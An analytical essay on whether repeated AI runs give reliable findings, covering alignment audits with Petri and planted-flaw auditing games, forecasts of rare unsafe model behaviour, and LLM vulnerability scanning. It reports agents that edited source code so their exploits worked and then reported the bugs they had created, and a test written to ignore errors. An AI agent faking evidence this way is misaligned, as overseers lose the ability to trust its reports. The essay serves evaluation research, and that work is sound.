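Some tools also gave different runs a common source of error. Every run that used Petri on a given target had access to the same 50 transcripts, mostly from scenarios about sabotage. Agents that read the transcript summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of the first group used their probes to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which agents without Petri almost never considered. Another tool altered the target's internal activity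 to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to misalignment it didn't have. Agents using that tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time.

Repeated runs can agree on a false finding because they all rely on the same evidence, like jurors who all hear the same misleading witness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues more broadly that AI agents doing alignment research are likely to produce convincing results with systematic, undetected errors even if they have no wish to sabotage the work, partly because they have to draw conclusions from correlated evidence.

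### Whether Petri's results repeat

Petri starts from a short instruction, called a seed, that describes a situation to test. An auditor model acts out the situation with the target model over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such scores change between runs. The researchers mainly tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, which works in a similar way and rates safety from 0 to 100. They ran each combination of target, auditor and judge ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. For ordinary models, a single run typically scored 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, while an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. They concluded that ten runs give a score stable to within about a point.

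But those nine runs are among the ten, so leaving out one run moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average. Dividing 8.3 by 9 gives 0.9, and any set of ten scores would show the same ninefold drop. If the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points from the average of a very long series of runs. That is precise enough to detect large differences between models but not differences of a point or two.

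On the same scenarios, Petri's "concerning" score separated ordinary models from versions with their refusals removed more than 99% of the time, and Gautam and colleagues judged it stable by ten runs. In SimpleAudit, however, the choice of auditor changed how targets compared, and an auditor based on GPT-5 made even the safe models fail, which erased most of the differences between targets. A repeatable score therefore holds only for one combination of auditor, judge and scenarios, and Gautam and colleagues warn that it still may not reflect safety in real use. They measured the stability of scores, which can stay the same while the specific problems behind them change.

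Repeated audits can also miss the same things each time. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested models with planted preferences and replaced Petri's 111 standard seeds, because those target misaligned behaviour and would have underreported an odd but harmless preference. Running the standard seeds again would not have helped much. Keeping conversations short can have a similar effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared audits of up to 30 turns with audits limited to 2 or 10, and the shorter ones didn't show the effect of fine-tuning. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that short conversations rarely put the target under enough sustained pressure.

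A target may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well in every run. Petri 2.0 (Anthropic, 2026) makes the scenarios more realistic to counter this, and also adds 70 new seeds.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

Auditors can question the target again to check whether a strange output was a fluke. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. The only reproducible one was that some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply. This appeared in about 20% of the transcripts, almost all from models with one type of training. The researchers traced it to faulty training data, corrected the data and retrained the models. In the worst-affected model, the rate dropped from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

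The other unplanned behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 new responses. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that these may be accidents of sampling rather than real side effects of training. The distinction matters little if the behaviour is harmless. But whatever the cause, a model that gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 responses will do so about 1,000 times in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small sample. They give each prompt an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. For a specific output, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the model never produces that output during the test. The forecast then takes four steps:

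1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* for several hundred prompts.
2. Convert each one into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Here is an invented example with a factor of 0.75:

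| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time and too low about a third of the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere.

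The overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous. With one response to each prompt, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting an unsafe behaviour, the behaviour is almost certain to appear at least once. An audit of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90% of the time, so most repetitions of that audit would produce the same wrong result, that the model is safe.

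These forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble those in real use. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users or attackers change their approach. An auditor also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate how often a known problem will occur but can't discover an unknown one.

### False findings on ordinary models

An auditing game always contains a flaw to find. Its success rates therefore measure how often investigations report a true finding, the *t* in the earlier likelihood ratios, but not *f*, how often they report a false one. In AuditBench, the investigator makes ten guesses in every run, and nine of them can be wrong without lowering the score of a successful run. An investigator that made the same nine guesses about every model could still do well.

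*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included models without a planted flaw. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. Anthropic also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

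Implanted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to implant a flaw can leave traces that make the model easier to audit than one whose bad tendencies developed more diffusely.

The AuditBench runs could provide a better estimate of *f*. They cover 56 targets and 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs for each combination, which gives 11,648 runs and over 100,000 guesses. Four of the targets were trained to flatter users, so the other 52 can serve as controls. Counting how often several runs report flattery in the same control model would show how readily false conclusions recur, although this would require checking whether the original Llama model already flattered users.

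## Reports of important bugs found in very few runs

Some of the most striking bugs that AI models have found came from only a few runs out of hundreds. People publish these cases because they succeeded, so the cases can't show how often a rare finding is true. But some include enough detail to work out what a voting filter would have done.

### Two bugs in the Linux kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, described a test in May 2025 of OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found one bug there by hand. During a Kerberos login, the code could release the memory that held a user's record and then keep using it, a type of flaw called a *use-after-free*.

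Heelan gave o3 the login code and the functions it calls, about 3,300 lines, and ran the same prompt 100 times. Eight runs found the bug, 66 reported no bug, and 28 reports were false. (These counts add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the difference.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in three runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. Heelan's prompt instructed the models to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, which may be why some runs reported no bug.

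Heelan then gave o3 the code for every command, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. Only one run found the Kerberos bug. While reading the output of the other runs, he noticed a report of a bug he hadn't known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. Two connections can share one session, and if one of them logs off, the kernel releases the user's record even though the other may still be using it. An attacker might exploit this to run code in the kernel. The bug has since been fixed.

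| Code given to o3 | Bug | Runs that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Login code, about 27,000 tokens | Kerberos bug, already known | 8 of 100 |
| All commands, about 100,000 tokens | Kerberos bug, already known | 1 of 100 |
| All commands, about 100,000 tokens | Log-off bug, new | at least 1 of 100 |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a summary of the post that o3 found the new bug in one run out of 100. Heelan gives that figure for the known bug and mentions only "a report" of the new one. Willison may still be right, because Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would fit one report of each bug in 100 runs. But Heelan doesn't explain how he arrived at that ratio, or give the cost of the runs or the number of false reports in the larger test.

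### What a vote would have done

Suppose a tool ran o3 eight times on the login code and, like the first version of Bugbot, kept only findings that at least two runs reported. The table applies the same binomial calculation as before to the detection rates Heelan measured for the Kerberos bug.

| Chance per run | At least one of eight runs | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (o3, login code) | 49% | 13% | 2% |
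| 3% (Claude Sonnet 3.7, login code) | 22% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1% (o3, all commands) | 8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

So eight runs would have found the bug about half the time, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the vote would have discarded it. These figures are rough, because eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Across that range, the bug's chance of surviving the vote runs from 4% to 34%.

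What the user would have gained in exchange depends on how many different claims the 28 false reports made, which Heelan doesn't report. We can work out the two extremes if we assume each report made one claim.

| The 28 false reports | Share of findings that are true, no vote | Share that are true after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 different claims | 18% | 63% |
| The same claim every time | 34% | 16% |

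In the first case, the vote removes almost every false claim, and the Kerberos bug is by far the most common finding even though 92% of runs miss it. In the second case, the false claim has a 70% chance of passing the vote, so voting makes the results worse.

Even the runs that found the Kerberos bug differed in whether they proposed an adequate fix. Heelan's own fix was to clear the pointer to the user's record after releasing the memory. He learned from the report of the new bug that this wasn't enough, because another connection could use the record in the moment before the pointer was cleared. When he went back to o3's earlier reports, some had made the same mistake and others had recognised the problem. A tool that merged the eight reports into one finding could easily have kept the inadequate fix.

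### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic published a larger search in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a bug that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It lies in the code for selective acknowledgement, which lets a computer tell the sender which parts of a data stream have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps that remain, and the bug needs three things to go wrong together:

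1. The kernel checks that the end of an acknowledged range is plausible, but not the start.
2. If one acknowledgement both removes the only gap and adds a new one, the kernel writes to an invalid address and crashes. This should be impossible, because the range would have to start both before the gap and after the last acknowledged byte.
3. Positions in the stream are 32-bit numbers that wrap around. If an attacker chooses a start about 2³¹ away from the real position, both comparisons come out true.

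Anyone who can connect to the machine can therefore crash it. Anthropic's search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The thousand runs don't show that the bug has a recurrence rate of one in a thousand, because Anthropic asked each agent to concentrate on a different file, partly to keep the agents from finding the same bug hundreds of times. Perhaps only one run concentrated on the file with this bug, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did. The number of runs measures the effort of searching a large program, not how reliably the model recognises one flaw.

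The agents could run the software to test their suspicions, and had to demonstrate any bug they reported. Another copy of the model then judged whether each bug was "real and interesting", and human specialists checked the most severe ones before Anthropic contacted the maintainers. OpenBSD has since fixed the bug in its code. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports these checks rejected, or how serious the several dozen other findings were.

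The same account describes two other searches. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg, costing about $10,000, found a 16-year-old flaw and several others. A tool that detects invalid memory access confirmed them, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives with it. On FreeBSD, several hours of scanning hundreds of files led to a 17-year-old flaw that gives an outsider full control of a machine. A working attack confirmed the flaw. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or the cost for this search.

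### The same bug with less code to read

Two security companies later tried to find the OpenBSD bug with other models, and their results show how much the chance of finding it again depends on the task. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models looked for the bug eight times each, first in the whole file and then in the one function that contains it. The table shows four of the models. The three parts of the bug correspond roughly to the three steps above.

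| Model | Whole file: names the right function | Function alone: at least two of the three parts | Function alone: all three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the whole file, the recurrence rate was zero. When it was given only the function, the rate was 100% if a report that left out one part of the bug counted as a match, and 13% if it didn't. The part it usually left out was apparently the wrap-around, without which the crash can't happen. Matching by keywords also gave full marks to a report by DeepSeek R1 that mentioned all three parts of the bug but concluded that the code was safe.

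Vidoc Security divided the code into chunks and had each model review it three times. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw every time.

Both companies sell security products and knew where the bug was. Semgrep's test also contained no safe functions, so it doesn't show how often the models would report a similar flaw where none existed. But the results suggest following up a one-off finding by asking the model again about that piece of code alone, which takes little compute. The answer would still need checking, because a systematic error would recur when the model was asked again.

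### Bugs that many people find at once

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran a much longer campaign. According to its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a single run of its first scanner found about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and the bugs that a single run found tended to be "simpler and less subtle". Cloudflare presents this as its experience and gives no breakdown. A subtle bug also isn't necessarily a serious one.

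By contrast, people who receive bug reports describe different researchers finding the same bugs. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), the Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He added that most were now correct and that there were daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before. In new documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's security team says that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. AISLE, the company behind HoF-Bench, reported one flaw in the cryptography library OpenSSL at the same time as researchers at three other organisations, although they may not all have used AI.

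These duplicates show that many real bugs can be found by several tools, but not that a typical run finds them. If 500 people each scan the kernel once and each scan has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug, about five people will find it, and there is a 96% chance that at least two will. The maintainers would keep getting reports of a bug that about 99% of the users missed.

Xint, which sells AI security testing, advises customers to prioritize findings that several scans share, and says that actionable findings stay consistent across scans. That may be true of its own product, but it doesn't fit Heelan's experiment or the confirmed flaws in earlier sections, about half of which appeared in only one of two runs.

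### The missing count of failures

The OpenBSD and ksmbd bugs refute the idea that a finding must be false if most runs don't report it, but they don't show what share of such findings are true. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 runs and announces 30 real bugs, each found once, without saying how many false claims the runs produced. If there were 30 false claims, also made once each, a one-off finding had a 50% chance of being true. If there were 3,000, the chance was about 1%.

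Heelan is unusual in counting his false reports, and Cloudflare also counts the findings it discards. By June 2026, its scanner had produced 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 (58%) survived validation. Validation requires a test that demonstrates the bug in unmodified code, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. The other 42% weren't all false, since they include duplicates and findings that still needed someone to reproduce them. Cloudflare doesn't give the total cost or the number of runs, or separate candidates that appeared once from those that appeared repeatedly.

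Cloudflare could probably use its records to measure how often candidate bugs found in only one run survive validation, and whether the survivors are more serious than bugs that recur. When a later run finds a known bug again, its system reopens the existing record instead of creating a new one. The system also assigns a severity to the bugs it sends to engineers.

### Whether rare findings are more serious

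Cases like OpenBSD are poor evidence for the stronger claim that the findings a model rarely makes tend to be the important ones. People don't write articles about trivial bugs that took 1,000 runs to find, and Anthropic's last checking step deliberately removed minor bugs. Even so, Carlini and colleagues judged the FFmpeg flaw to be not critical and hard to turn into an attack. In everyday code review, the limited evidence from Kodus and Cursor suggests that rarer findings tend to matter less.

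Both patterns could be real, because maintainers of old code have already fixed the serious bugs that were easy to find. Take an invented program that began with 100 severe and 100 minor bugs, half of each kind easy to find. Over the years, its maintainers fixed 45 of the easy severe bugs but only ten of the easy minor ones:

| Bugs that remain | Severe | Minor | Share that are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
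| Easy to find | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Hard to find | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Severity and difficulty were unrelated at first, but now the hard bugs are much more likely to be severe. This effect should be absent in a new pull request, which has no such history. Even for old code, the table covers only real bugs, so it isn't evidence that a one-off claim is true.

No published study of model scans seems to have tested whether severity and recurrence are related. The data from Simecek and colleagues could help test this, since they recorded the severity of their 95 vulnerabilities and released the results of every pass. Anyone using the data would have to compare bugs within one programming language, because the models found flaws in C much less often. All 95 vulnerabilities were serious enough to receive a CVE number, so the data can't show how often models find trivial bugs.

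A test of this kind needs severity ratings that don't come from a model. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) compared eight models' ratings of bug reports with the official ones. Of 25 reports officially rated low severity, no model rated more than one as low. The paper's explanation is that one plausible attack is enough for a high rating, but a report rarely gives enough information to be confident that no worse attack exists, which a low rating requires. If a model rated one-off findings, many would therefore look important even if most were minor.

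Anthropic reports much better severity ratings, with human experts agreeing exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings for human review, so the sample probably contained few minor bugs and was a weak test of whether Claude can recognise them.

### The dispute in usability testing

Researchers who test whether software is easy to use have argued since the early 1990s about whether severe problems affect more people than minor ones do. They watch people attempt tasks and count how many run into each problem. If severe problems do affect more people, a test with five participants will catch most of them. *The Relationship Between Problem Frequency and Problem Severity in Usability Evaluations* reviews the evidence, using correlations that run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link.

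Robert Virzi found that severe problems were more common than less severe ones. In his 1990 study, 20 students tried out a software calendar and ran into 40 problems, and the correlation between severity and frequency was 0.46. The raters knew how often each problem had occurred, which may have influenced them. For a second study, published in 1992, Virzi asked six outside experts to rate the severity of 17 problems without giving them the frequencies, but he didn't report the correlation. In both studies, the first five participants ran into virtually all the severe problems.

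James Lewis tried to replicate the result in 1994 with 15 people using office software. He recorded 145 problems, about half of which affected only one participant. He found a correlation of 0.06 between severity and frequency, which is indistinguishable from zero, and recommended treating the two as independent.

Across six studies, including those by Virzi and Lewis, the average correlation was 0.22. The review then added nine new tests with 99 participants in total, in which evaluators rated problems from descriptions that left out the frequencies. The average correlation in these tests was 0.06, and only one of the nine differed significantly from zero. The correlation between evaluators' ratings was 0.52, and that much noise can hide a real link. But when two such ratings are averaged, a correlation of 0.46, which Virzi found, should still appear as about 0.38, so noise in the ratings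 alone doesn't explain the difference between the results.

People in a usability test differ from one another far more than runs of one model do, so the numbers don't apply to code scans. But the dispute was about whether severe problems are more common than minor ones or equally common. None of the 15 correlations showed a significant tendency for rarer problems to be more severe.

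## Verification compared with repetition

Recurrence is an uncertain guide to whether a finding is true and a poor guide to whether it matters, so a user may prefer not to filter by it. The user can instead keep every distinct finding from all runs and check each one using evidence other than repetition. A flaw that one run in a hundred reports can then pass the check as easily as a flaw that every run reports. The list to check is longer, though, because it also contains every false claim from every run.

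### Picking out rare right answers

The clearest comparisons between voting and checking come from maths and programming problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer 128 competition maths problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 samples, at least one was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.44%. Over the same range, the best accuracy from choosing one answer by a vote or with a scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Repeated attempts helped more in programming, because a project's own tests can identify a working fix. On a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

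Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, say this happens because a vote selects the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong. They analysed 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems from a very small Llama model. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only about 20%. That last figure is the most relevant to code review, where a filter usually requires a finding to appear in a fixed share of runs. A filter that required a majority would have kept the right answer on only that 20% of problems.

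A check can recover those answers only if it is good enough. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* states that a strong verifier can find correct answers too rare to win a vote. Korman (2026) measured the difference in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. A small Qwen3 model answered each question 32 times. Korman trained a second copy to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer, then used that copy as a verifier. It gave a high score if the original reasoning was likely given the answer. Countdown questions ask for an arithmetic expression that turns four numbers into a target. The table covers only questions with both right and wrong samples.

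| Questions | Vote is right | Verifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 99.7% | 92.7% |

When most samples were right, the verifier added almost nothing on Countdown and made results worse on GSM8K. When most were wrong, it did far better than the vote on Countdown, but on GSM8K it still usually chose a wrong answer. Korman notes that a Countdown answer reveals much more of the solution than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. An ordinary program could check a Countdown answer perfectly. A bug report that names the line and gives an input that triggers the bug is probably more like a Countdown answer, and a general warning about weak security is more like a GSM8K answer.

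### Five kinds of check

Checks on code findings differ in how much they rely on a model's judgement. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | How a false or harmless finding can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A second model tries to refute the finding | The model found no convincing objection | Both models misread the code in the same way |
| A generated test fails | The code doesn't do what the test requires | The test requires the wrong thing |
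| The program crashes, or a sanitizer reports an error | Something really goes wrong on this input | No attacker can supply the input |
| An exploit works | An attacker with the assumed access can do harm | No real attacker has that access |
| A patch stops the exploit, and removing the patch restores it | The harm depends on the code that the patch changes | The assumed access is still unrealistic |

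A *sanitizer* is a tool that watches a running program for errors such as reading memory it has already released.

Galea Curmi and Wilde grade findings on a similar scale from T0 to T5. T0 is the model's unchecked report. T1 means the same model still accepts the finding in a fresh session, and T2 means a different model fails to refute it. T3 requires a working demonstration, and T4 requires that the demonstration fail on patched code. T5 requires confirmation by the maintainers or a CVE number.

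### A second model as critic

Asking a model to refute a finding takes little compute, and many tools do it, including Bugbot with its validator. In an October 2026 study, Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports before anyone else saw them, then examined the reports that 12 of the models had rejected. Of 1,232 explicitly rejected reports, 680 (55%) were true, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain.

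The loss was smaller than this suggests, because a model often rejected one report of a flaw but kept another of the same flaw. After merging duplicates within each run, the self-checks kept 3,979 true findings and lost 455, or about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its true findings, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%. The self-checks also missed some false reports, and up to about a third of the security findings that passed them failed later confirmation.

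A critic from the same model may also make the same mistake as the finder. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this with questions about medical images. Six small models answered the questions, then judged answers in fresh sessions. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong answers. When each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them, its odds of accepting its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times its odds of accepting the others'. These ratios are adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At these ratios, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

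When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier error, it still gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Verifying this way is just another run, so it has the same weakness as repetition. Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model name one visible difference between the proposed answer and a rival, then look at the image for that difference alone. This withdrew 24% of the false acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. The equivalent for code would be to ask which line checks that a file belongs to the user, instead of asking whether the report is right. The percentages come from small models and medical images, so they can't be applied to code, but the mechanism could be the same.

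Using a different model to verify findings is an obvious precaution, but its benefit is hard to isolate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. The experiment also measured how well models find errors, and a model that finds different errors isn't necessarily good at refuting false findings.

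Cloudflare combines several of these precautions. The agent that searches for bugs must first state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses. Ordinary code confirms that the cited files exist and that the proposed test and patch are well formed. Another agent then tries to disprove the finding, and it can't file any findings of its own. A second system, built on a different model, checks each remaining finding against the latest code and assesses whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production. This second system received 13,841 findings, including reports from another scanner. It removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that carried little risk or belonged to another repository, and sent the other 7,245 to engineers.

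Cloudflare's first validation stage used to reject 40% of findings and now rejects 11%. Cloudflare credits better information at the start of each scan, but a more lenient validator would also lower the rejection rate. Cloudflare gives no false-negative rate because, it says, nobody has a list of every real bug. Without that list, it can't measure how many bugs the whole system misses, but it could still re-examine a sample of rejected findings to see how many were real, as Galea Curmi and Wilde did.

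### Tests that a model writes

A test replaces part of the model's judgement with the behaviour of the program. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that writes a particular kind of test:

1. It reads the code and documentation and proposes a *property*, a rule that should hold for every valid input. For example, the output of a sorting function should never decrease from one item to the next.
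2. It writes a test of the property, and a testing library generates many inputs in search of one that breaks the rule.
3. If the test fails, the agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong. If the test passes, the agent considers whether it was too easy. One test had passed only because the agent had written it to ignore errors.
4. It reports a bug if it is confident that the code is at fault.

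The agent tested a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values. Some of the numbers came out negative because of a rounding problem. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but the bug was real, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix from the researchers.

The agent using Claude Opus 4.1 produced 984 reports across more than 100 Python packages. The researchers selected 50 and judged 56% of them to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting. A failing test is therefore far from proof of a bug. In one case, a function that calculates the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. The agent had described the function's behavior correctly but was wrong about what the function should do. Running the agent again could easily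 have produced the same test and the same failure.

Claude then scored every report on a 15-point scale. Of the top-scoring reports, 86% described real bugs and 81% were worth reporting. Recurrence is therefore one of several possible ways to decide which findings to check first.

### Crashes, exploits and patches

*The History Is the Detector* also reports results from the stage the Pillow scans left out, in which BUGSTONE-E2E tries to trigger each finding in a running program. An agent builds the program in an isolated machine and switches on sanitizers where possible. For each finding, another agent looks for an input that reaches the suspect code and produces a visible effect, such as a crash. The system then restores the machine to its original state so one test can't affect the next.

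Across 14 projects, the scans produced 2,933 distinct findings, of which 2,125 went through this stage:

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime evidence, such as a crash or sanitizer report | 644 | 30% |
| Rejected as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 | 52% |
| An argument from the code, but no runtime evidence | 382 | 18% |

Of the 644 findings with runtime evidence, 224 had a live demonstration of an attack and 62 met the system's strictest standard for an exploitable flaw. The numbers fall at each step partly because many real bugs aren't exploitable and partly because building an exploit takes more work than causing a crash.

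Agents can produce false demonstrations without intending to deceive. Cloudflare reports that some agents edited the source code to make an exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that proved only that a function for running commands did its job. Cloudflare requires demonstrations to run on unmodified code, which prevents the first problem. The requirement to name an attacker is meant to catch empty demonstrations, such as one where the attacker already has the access the attack is supposed to provide.

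To test a patch, BUGSTONE-E2E applies it and repeats the attack, which should now fail. It then removes the patch and repeats the attack again, which should succeed. Without the last step, an attack that failed because the test machine had broken down would look like a successful repair. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but 12 were for in-house exercises and the other 11 were for a public library for which the main scan results list no runtime evidence. The outcomes also came from the agent's own transcripts, not from an independent rerun.

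Even a genuine pass is better evidence that the bug is real than that the patch repairs it properly. A patch that disabled the whole feature would also stop the attack, and removing that patch would bring the attack back. Cloudflare usually reruns only the affected test, which may miss damage elsewhere, but its system never merges a change without a person's review.

### When a finding can't be tested

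The 382 findings without runtime evidence aren't known to be false, and neither are the 808 that never reached the runtime stage, 704 of them in the operating system FreeBSD. *The History Is the Detector* calls such cases "unverified rather than benign". A test may be impossible because the program needs special hardware, a missing dependency or an input that nobody has, and these obstacles are little evidence about whether the bug is real.

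The scanner looks better or worse depending on how such findings are counted. Runtime evidence supports 22% of all 2,933 findings, 30% of those examined, and 37% of those that ended in either runtime evidence or rejection. None of these percentages is the scanner's precision, because some rejected findings may be real bugs that aren't exploitable and some untested ones may be exploitable.

A test that runs and fails to trigger the bug does count as evidence, to the extent that it would have triggered a real one. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being true, and testers manage to trigger 60% of real bugs of this kind. After a failed attempt, the chance is

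0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

If the program wouldn't even build, the chance is still 30%.

Cloudflare's stated policy is to treat a finding without a working demonstration as fake. This keeps its engineers' queue short but will sometimes dismiss a real finding. In practice, it keeps a separate count of plausible findings that still need to be reproduced. Its agents can also add what they lack to a list of requests, and the system repeats the task once a person has supplied it. One request was for a FreeBSD machine to confirm an attack.

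### Flaws that cause no crash

Some flaws leave the program running normally. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, describe a payment system whose cancel function checked that a payment belonged to the right website, but not that it belonged to the person cancelling it. Any user of the site could cancel somebody else's payment. A sanitizer would not detect this, because the program runs without error. A test with two accounts and a payment could detect it, but somebody first has to decide that one user shouldn't be able to cancel another's payment.

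The other example is a login function that gives the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that an attacker can't learn who has an account. But the function processes the password, which is slow, only if the user exists, so an attacker can tell from the response time whether an account exists. A test for this flaw would have to measure many response times.

Liu and Böhme's tool, CREED, looks for such flaws by having a model infer what the developer assumed and when that assumption would fail. It correctly explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities and produced 7.9 reports for each known vulnerability it found. Some of the other reports also looked plausible, so the true ratio of false reports to real flaws is probably lower. A scanner that accepted only crashes would discard flaws like these, no matter how many runs reported them. A person who knows what the system is supposed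 to allow often has to make the final check.

### When a check is worth its cost

The choice between checking a finding and discarding it can be put as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is true, *L* the loss that a successful check would avoid, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking costs *c* whatever the result, and ignoring the finding costs *pL* on average. So a check is worthwhile when

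*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a finding that appears in only one run has a 5% chance of being true, costs $50 to check, and would lead to a $10,000 loss if it were true and ignored. Checking it saves an expected 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, ten times the cost of the check. Checking 100 such findings costs $5,000 and avoids about $50,000 in losses, even though about 95 of them turn out to be false. Discarding them because they appeared only once would save the $5,000 but lead to about $50,000 in losses.

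*L* should allow for the chance that the flaw never does any harm and for the cost of repairing it. If the check recognises only a share of true findings, we also multiply the left side by that share. At 60%, the expected saving is $300, still well above $50.

Recurrence enters the rule only through *p*. Here are three invented findings, each with a $50 check:

| Finding | Runs that report it | Chance it is true | Loss avoided | Expected saving |
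|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can read private files | 3 of 5 | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Any user can delete another user's files | 1 of 5 | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| Error message is misleading | 5 of 5 | 90% | $40 | $36 |

The unanimous finding comes last and isn't worth a $50 check. When two findings have similar losses and costs, the one more likely to be true should come first, and recurrence is a reasonable way to estimate which one that is if nothing better is available. Systematic errors can make this estimate wrong, as in the earlier calculation, where findings that appeared in four of five runs were true more often than findings that appeared in all five.

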